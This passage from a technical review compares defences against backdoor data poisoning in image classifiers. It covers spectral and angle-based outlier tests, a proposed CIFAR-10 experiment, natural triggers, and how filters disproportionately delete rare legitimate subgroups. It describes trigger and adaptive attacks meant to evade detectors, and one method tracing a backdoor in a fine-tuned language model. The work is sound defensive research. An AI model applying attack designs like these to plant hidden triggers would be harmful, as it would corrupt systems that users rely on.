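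Whitening also requires the inputs that ROMA was supposed to avoid. The defender has to choose k, and SPECTRE's robust whitening needs the poison ratio ε.

Ordinary whitening doesn't need ε, but it shrinks the separation between clean and poisoned columns, so their averages can be at most 1/√(γ(1−γ)) standard deviations apart. For 250 poisoned images among 5,000 clean ones, that limit is 4.7. With k = 60 and poison that varies as much as the clean data in the other directions, two poisoned columns would typically have a cosine of 0.27. For 50 poisoned images, the limit rises to 10 and the cosine to 0.63. Both cosines are below the cutoff.

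### The closest published tests

Two published methods come close to the angle test, and they disagree about whether similarity or isolation marks the poison. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *PiDAn*, look for similarity. They centre the features, scale every column to length 1 and remove the top k principal directions of the class. They then look for the weights a that make the weighted sum of what remains as long as possible:

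maximise aᵀXᵀ(I − PPᵀ)Xa subject to aᵀa = 1

Here X is the matrix of scaled columns and P contains the k directions. Columns that share a direction outside the removed subspace get large weights because they reinforce one another. The defender splits the weights into two groups with k-means and treats the smaller group as poison.

Wang and colleagues report that this identified 95% of the poisoned examples, but in their ImageNet tests, 400 of the 1,200 images in the target class were poisoned, a far larger share than in most of the cases above. Their method also requires choosing k, and it centres the features using clean test images, which the defender here doesn't have.

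Their results also suggest that poison is not always easy to separate from clean data. In three traffic-sign tests, a linear classifier was only 68–77% accurate even when given the true labels of the clean and poisoned features. If the two groups overlap this much, the reversed test might find few unusually close pairs.

Huang and colleagues look for isolated images by measuring the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour in CLIP features. This score is the most similar to ROMA's. With a ResNet-50 image encoder and a patch trigger in 0.01% of the data, a poisoned image had a larger distance than a clean one 99.75% of the time. For a clean-label attack the figure was 96.8%, but with a vision transformer it dropped to 69.2%.

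This success probably doesn't carry over to a class of CIFAR-10 images, where the poison is more concentrated. If a class has 250 poisoned images among 5,250, a batch of 1,024 contains about 49 of them. Huang and colleagues illustrate the method with the 16th-nearest neighbour. With 49 poisoned images in the batch, a poisoned image's 16th-nearest neighbour is likely to be another poisoned image.

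But Huang and colleagues also report that their local outlier methods still work when 10% of the data are poisoned. Some of these methods compare an image's distance to its neighbours with those neighbours' distances to their own neighbours, so they can detect a region sparser than its surroundings. In CLIP, poisoned images may be less tightly packed than clean ones even when they share a trigger. That possibility counts against the reversed reading, although the difference could arise because CLIP learns from captions instead of class labels.

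Huang and colleagues mainly evaluated how well the scores rank the images, and in their clean-up test they removed a fixed 10% of the data. Their method doesn't determine how many images to delete, so a defender would still need to choose a cutoff.

### A decisive experiment

An experiment on CIFAR-10 could test all these predictions. It should use Hayase and colleagues' 32-layer ResNet so the results can be compared with SPECTRE's. The table gives a possible design.

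| Element | Settings |
|---|---|
| Poisoned images in one class | 0, 31, 62, 125, 250 and 500 |
| Attacks | One pixel, three pixels, periodic pattern, clean-label, Narcissus and two adaptive attacks |
| Layers | A middle layer, SPECTRE's layer (4,096 features) and the final pooled layer (64 features) |
| Angle tests | Raw, raw with adjusted threshold, centred, and whitened in reverse |
| Whitening | Robust with the true ε, robust with an assumed 500 poisoned images, and ordinary |
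| Baselines | SPECTRE with the true count, 50 and 500; spectral signatures with the true count and 500; FLARE; random deletion |

The poison counts start at 31 because smaller attacks seldom work. With 15 poisoned images, none of the main attacks that Hayase and colleagues tried worked on more than 2% of triggered test images. With 31, the strongest worked on 32%.

Many published tests cover only larger amounts. *Distilling Cognitive Backdoor Patterns within an Image* (2023) tested poison rates of 1% to 10% of the whole CIFAR-10 training set and found that spectral signatures and Activation Clustering were quite sensitive to the rate. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) converts such a rate into the poisoned share of the target class using p/(q + p), where p is the poison rate and q is the class's original share of the dataset. Since q is 10%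 for CIFAR-10, rates of 1% to 10% give a γ of roughly 9% to 50%.

The runs with no poison are essential, because nine of the ten classes a defender examines may be clean. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* includes such runs on chest X-rays, but its detection scores are undefined for them because they contain no poison to detect. The measure for clean classes should be the share of images each method deletes.

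The adaptive attacks test whether the methods depend on a tight cluster. Adaptive-Blend reduces the separation between clean and poisoned features. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) describes another attack, in which the target class is "dog" and the trigger is a picture of a dog's face, 16 pixels wide. The attacker blends a different random 8 × 8 crop of the picture into each poisoned image. The poisoned images then share no fixed patch, and real dogs have the same features that make these images look like dogs.

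The measurement that takes the least compute requires no retraining. The researchers would plot each column's nearest-neighbour angle at every layer and after each kind of preprocessing, with separate plots for clean and poisoned images. The plots would show whether poisoned images are closer together than clean ones, as the reversed test assumes, or more isolated, as in CLIP. The researchers should repeat the measurement after removing near-duplicates, to see how many of the close clean pairs these account for.

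For the main comparison, the researchers would choose one layer in advance, delete the images that each method flags, retrain, and measure how often the backdoor still works. They need to test the retrained model because a backdoor can still work when only a little poison remains. They would also delete the same number of images at random to see how much of any improvement comes from training on less data.

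The experiment needs a modest amount of compute. With three repetitions of every condition, it requires about 1,200 training runs. Hayase and colleagues trained roughly 280 networks in about 100 GPU-hours on consumer graphics cards from 2018, so it would take around 420 GPU-hours on the same hardware.

The calculations above predict that the raw and centred tests will delete almost nothing at SPECTRE's layer, whatever the amount of poison. The prediction would be wrong if either test flagged a substantial share of the poisoned images there. It does not extend to the final pooled layer, where 64 features give a cutoff cosine of 0.76, which centred clean columns could fail to reach.

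The reversed test would be worth using if it deleted less than about 1% of the images in clean classes and left a weaker backdoor than SPECTRE does with a wrong count. But a defender would have little need for a parameter-free test if SPECTRE worked as well with an assumed count of 500 as with the true count and deleted few images from clean classes.

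## Can an outlier test tell poison from a rare but legitimate feature?

An outlier test can't tell poison from a rare legitimate feature unless the defender assumes something about what clean data look like. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that this is true of every poison detector, because a trigger can be the same as a feature that already occurs in the data.

One of their examples uses ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They pasted computer-generated hats onto some training images of cats and left the labels unchanged. The trained classifier then tended to label other images as cats when they added a hat. The hat works as a trigger, but hats also appear, rarely, in the original photographs.

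In another example, a classifier trained on ordinary ImageNet tends to predict "tennis ball" when someone adds a tennis ball to an unrelated image. By most definitions that is a backdoor, although nobody planted it. Khaddaj and colleagues also cite a similar finding that adding antlers to a CIFAR-10 image makes a prediction of "deer" more likely.

Such features seem common. Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, searched existing image collections for everyday objects that could act as triggers. Models trained with these objects as triggers behaved like models trained on purpose-built backdoor datasets. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) likewise found triggers of the same form as planted ones in cleanly trained models.

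*EX-RAY* (2021) tries to separate poison from legitimate features. It compares the internal features that distinguish two classes with those that a suspected trigger changes, and treats the trigger as natural if the two sets largely overlap. But it needs a threshold for the overlap, and it also needs some clean images, which the defender here does not have.

### The assumption behind the column-outlier model

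The column-outlier model assumes that clean columns lie in a low-dimensional subspace. ROMA does not need the defender to supply γ or r, but it still assumes that clean columns have close neighbours and outliers have none. In the toy class with three features, the bad column (0.5, 0.5, −0.5) could be a poisoned image or the class's only photograph of a bird in flight. The matrix is the same in both cases, so ROMA gives the column a score of 90° either way, and no other test computed from the matrix alone could tell the two apart.

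The theorem for Outlier Pursuit shows how much the model can demand of clean data. Suppose that only m of the N₁ clean images extend in some direction of the clean subspace. At least one of them then has a leverage of 1/m or more, so μr is at least N₁/m. With N₂ outliers, the theorem's condition becomes

N₂ ≤ 9m/121.

The guarantee therefore requires every legitimate feature with its own direction to appear in more than 13 times as many images as there are poisoned ones. With 50 poisoned images, each such feature must appear in at least 673 clean images. Few rare features would meet this condition, though the method may work without it.

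ROMA is less strict, because a clean image needs only one close neighbour to be kept. It would keep two similar photographs of birds in flight but flag one that had no close match. The reversed test, which flags close pairs, would remove the two similar photographs and keep the isolated one, so the choice of rule affects which rare images the defender loses.

The poison also need not be an outlier. Khaddaj and colleagues point out that poisoned and clean examples need not be separable in the representation.

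### Looking for the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. This assumption is about the trigger's effect on the model, so it doesn't depend on where the poisoned examples lie in the representation.

A feature here is any property that an image either has or lacks, such as cat ears or a trigger. Its strength is the amount by which one more training image with the feature helps the model on other images that have it. Let g(k) be the model's average margin on images with the feature when exactly k training images have it, leaving out the image being tested. The margin is the model's score for the labelled class minus its highest score for any other class. The strength is

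s(k) = g(k+1) − g(k).

For a backdoor, g starts low because a model trained without poison does not give triggered images the attacker's label, and it ends high because the attack works. It must therefore rise steeply somewhere in between.

The detection algorithm has four steps.

1. Train many models on random halves of the training set and record each model's margin on every image.
2. For each image z, fit a linear formula that predicts its margin from which training images were present. The formula gives every training image a weight, which estimates how much its presence raises the margin on z.
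3. Search for groups of images that raise one another's margins most. The strength of a group is approximately the average, over its members z, of the mean weight of the group's images on z minus the mean weight of all other images on z.
4. Score each image by how often it appears in these groups, counting small groups more heavily, and delete the top 10%.

Finding the strongest group exactly is intractable, and the defender doesn't know its size, so the algorithm tries ten sizes, from 10 to 5,120 images. For each size, it runs 1,000 searches. Each search starts from a random group and swaps images in and out as long as the strength increases. Like the reversed angle test, the algorithm looks for examples that belong together, but it measures this by their effect on training instead of the angles between their features.

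Khaddaj and colleagues tested the method on eight attacks on CIFAR-10. Without a defence, the backdoors worked on 16% to 99% of triggered images. After clean-up and retraining, none worked on more than 3.6%. With SPECTRE, five of the six backdoors tested still worked more than 18% of the time.

Inverse Self-Paced Learning, an earlier method, did as well as the strongest-feature method on six of the eight attacks and kept more of the model's accuracy. It assumes that poisoned examples do not improve accuracy on clean ones. On two clean-label attacks, it left the backdoor working on 10% and 26% of triggered images, compared with 3.6% and 3.4% for the strongest-feature method.

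The main obstacle is compute, because each experiment required training 100,000 models. With a small network that trains in about 40 seconds, this took roughly a day on 16 data-centre GPUs, or about 380 GPU-hours, for one dataset of small images.

A defender who has seen the backdoor triggered can avoid the assumption and most of this loss. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) starts from a prompt that produces the unwanted behaviour in a fine-tuned language model and traces that behaviour back to training examples. When 5% of 5,000 examples were poisoned, its method identified the poisoned ones with nearly 100% precision. But a defender screening data before the unwanted behaviour has appeared has no such prompt.

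### When the trigger is not the strongest feature

The assumption failed in one of the eight experiments, in which 5% of the training set, or 2,500 images, was poisoned. A random half of the training set contains about 1,250 poisoned images, which was enough for the model to learn the backdoor fully. Adding one more made almost no difference, so the measured strength was close to zero. Even with the poison's identity supplied, a poisoned image had a higher estimated strength than a clean one only 61% of the time.

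Khaddaj and colleagues fixed this by training each model on 30% of the data, which raised the figure to 99%. They also deleted 20% of the images in that experiment instead of 10%. They diagnosed the problem by plotting the strength of the trigger, which a defender couldn't do without knowing the trigger. So although the method doesn't take the poison count as an input, its settings still depend on that count.

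A legitimate feature can also be stronger than the trigger. Khaddaj and colleagues give a rare dog breed as an example of a strong feature, because a few more pictures of it quickly improve accuracy on that breed. Their formal assumption compares the trigger only with features that occur in the same number of images. But the algorithm searches many sizes, so a breed with 20 pictures can compete with a trigger that appears in 750.

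They answer that any stronger feature would itself make a more effective trigger, so they see no reason for a defence to single out the planted one. That makes sense for finding weaknesses in the model, but it is a poor reason to delete the data, because a classifier still has to learn what a tennis ball looks like.

Even a clean dataset has a strongest feature, and the 10% rule would delete 5,000 images from a clean CIFAR-10. All eight experiments contained poison, so they don't show how much harm this would do. With 1.5% poison, at least 4,250 of the 5,000 deleted images were clean, and across the eight experiments the clean-up lowered ordinary accuracy by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points.

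### Whom a filter removes

A small drop in average accuracy can hide a much larger drop on rare cases. Suppose a CIFAR-10 class has a distinctive subgroup of 40 images among its 5,000, and a filter deletes all of them. If the network then misclassifies every test image of that kind, overall accuracy falls by only 0.08 percentage points. Accuracy varied by about that much between repeated runs in Han and colleagues' tests, so the defender would not notice the drop.

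Rare examples matter because networks often have to memorise them. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020) found that networks memorise outliers and mislabelled examples, but also unusual examples that significantly improve accuracy on similar test images. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) describes the usual theoretical assumptions that rare subpopulations make up perhaps 5–10% of a dataset and that a learning algorithm cannot reliably tell their atypical members from noise. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (Zhou, Ma and Ge, 2025) proves that memorising rare features can also help a linear model handle combinations of them that were absent from its training data.

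*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a network trained with a penalty that prevented memorisation, on a version of ImageNet in which some classes have few training images. The network failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 images, while performance on larger classes sometimes improved. The penalty deletes no data, so this is only indirect evidence about filtering.

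The most direct measurement comes from Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*. Their filter protects privacy by removing examples that a model is likely to memorise, but they describe it as related to the detectors of Tran and colleagues and of Hayase and colleagues. They ran it on handwritten digits labelled even or odd, with most even digits coloured red and most odd digits blue.

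| Share of digits in their class's usual colour | Removed from digits in the rare colour | Removed from digits in the usual colour |
|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 100% | 1.1–1.2% |
| 95% | 21–28% | 0.3–0.6% |
| 90% | 9–12% | 0.5–0.8% |
| 75% | 3–4% | 0.8–1.1% |

These rates imply that the filter removed about 1.6% of the data every time. When the rare group made up 0.5% of the data, it was smaller than the number of deletions, and the filter removed all of it. Spectral signatures and SPECTRE also delete a preset number of examples, so they could do the same to a small subgroup. A test that doesn't have to flag any examples has an advantage here.

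Research on outlier detection in general has similar findings. *FairOD* (2020) found that the more a minority group is outnumbered, the more often detectors flag it relative to the majority. *Outlier Detection Bias Busted* (2024) adds that natural differences in how spread out or varied groups are can also cause this disparity. In the face images studied in *Foundations for Unfairness in Anomaly Detection* (2024), many of the outliers were African Americans, who made up under 15% of the dataset. Groups who wore varied styles of hat were also over-represented among the outliers.

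Filters for language-model training data also remove some people's text more than others'. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports and tested the filters that developers use against harmful content. The filters reduced harmful text but also made vulnerable groups less well represented. *Data Caricatures* (2025) notes that the block list for C4, a collection of web text, disproportionately removes African American Language. These filters look for offensive or low-quality text, so the results don't show how a poison detector would behave.

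Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues (2026) warn in *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* that a poisoning defence may mistake harmless subgroup differences for an attack. They recommend reporting defence performance for each subgroup, which requires knowing the subgroups. Class labels alone would not reveal the colours in Modi and colleagues' digits, for example.

False alarms can also depend on the random seed used in training. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* reports that changing only the seed could raise the false-alarm rate on clean CIFAR-10 data to 3%. At that rate, a filter would delete 1,500 of 50,000 clean images.

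### Deleting flagged examples or inspecting them

Automatic deletion can remove a lot of clean data, as Han and colleagues found when they tested a method called EPIC. Like ROMA, EPIC drops training examples that are isolated from the others, but it compares their gradients, meaning the changes each example would make to the model. In tests with 500 poisoned images designed to make a network misclassify one chosen picture, EPIC removed about 20,000 of the 50,000 training images. Fewer than 60 of those were poisoned, whereas random deletion would have caught about 200, so the poisoned images were evidently less isolated than the clean ones.

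Afterwards, the attack succeeded in only 5–10% of trials, so a defender who measured only attack success would think EPIC worked. FLARE had a similar problem against the Narcissus attack. It reduced the backdoor's success rate from 91% to 5%, but the retrained network's accuracy fell from 95% to 54%.

Sending flagged images to human inspectors could save some of the clean ones. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) had 48 annotators inspect sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, a tenth of them poisoned. The annotators missed over 86% of clean-label poison but only about 11% of the poison when the attack also changed the label. They wrongly flagged 9% of the clean images.

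Suppose a detector flags 375 images in a class, including all 250 poisoned ones. Deleting all of them also removes 125 clean images. If inspectors with these error rates review the 375 first, they save about 114 of the clean images. They also return about 27 poisoned images to the training set if the attack changed the labels, and at least 215 if it didn't. Inspection is therefore a reasonable safeguard against mislabelled poison, but in a clean-label attack an annotator's approval is weak evidence that an image is clean, so deletion is safer.

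Inspection can also help find the remaining poison. Han and colleagues' method, SAGE, compares each training image with 22 expert-verified images, two clean ones from each class and two poisoned ones. Against the attacks on a single picture, it found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images on average and removed fewer than 1,000 images in total. It was less effective against backdoors, which still worked on 13% to 46% of triggered images.

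The defender first has to find two poisoned images. If 1% of the data are poisoned and annotators catch 14% of the poisoned images they see, they would have to look at about 1,400 images, and they would mistake about 130 clean ones for poisoned. If they looked only at images a detector had flagged, and half of those were poisoned, they would need to look at about 30 and would mistake one or two clean ones for poisoned. Even an imprecise detector could therefore be useful for choosing which images to inspect.

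The choice of verified clean images affects which other clean images are wrongly flagged. With two verified images from each class, SAGE removed about 200 clean images. When Han and colleagues instead drew the verified images at random from the whole dataset, it removed 1,500 to 2,200. The choice probably matters within a class too, so a defender who wants to protect a rare subgroup should include verified examples of it.

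A defender can also keep the flagged images without trusting them. Huang and colleagues suggest combining detection with training methods that treat unflagged data as safe and flagged data as risky. A rare image flagged by mistake could then still contribute to training.
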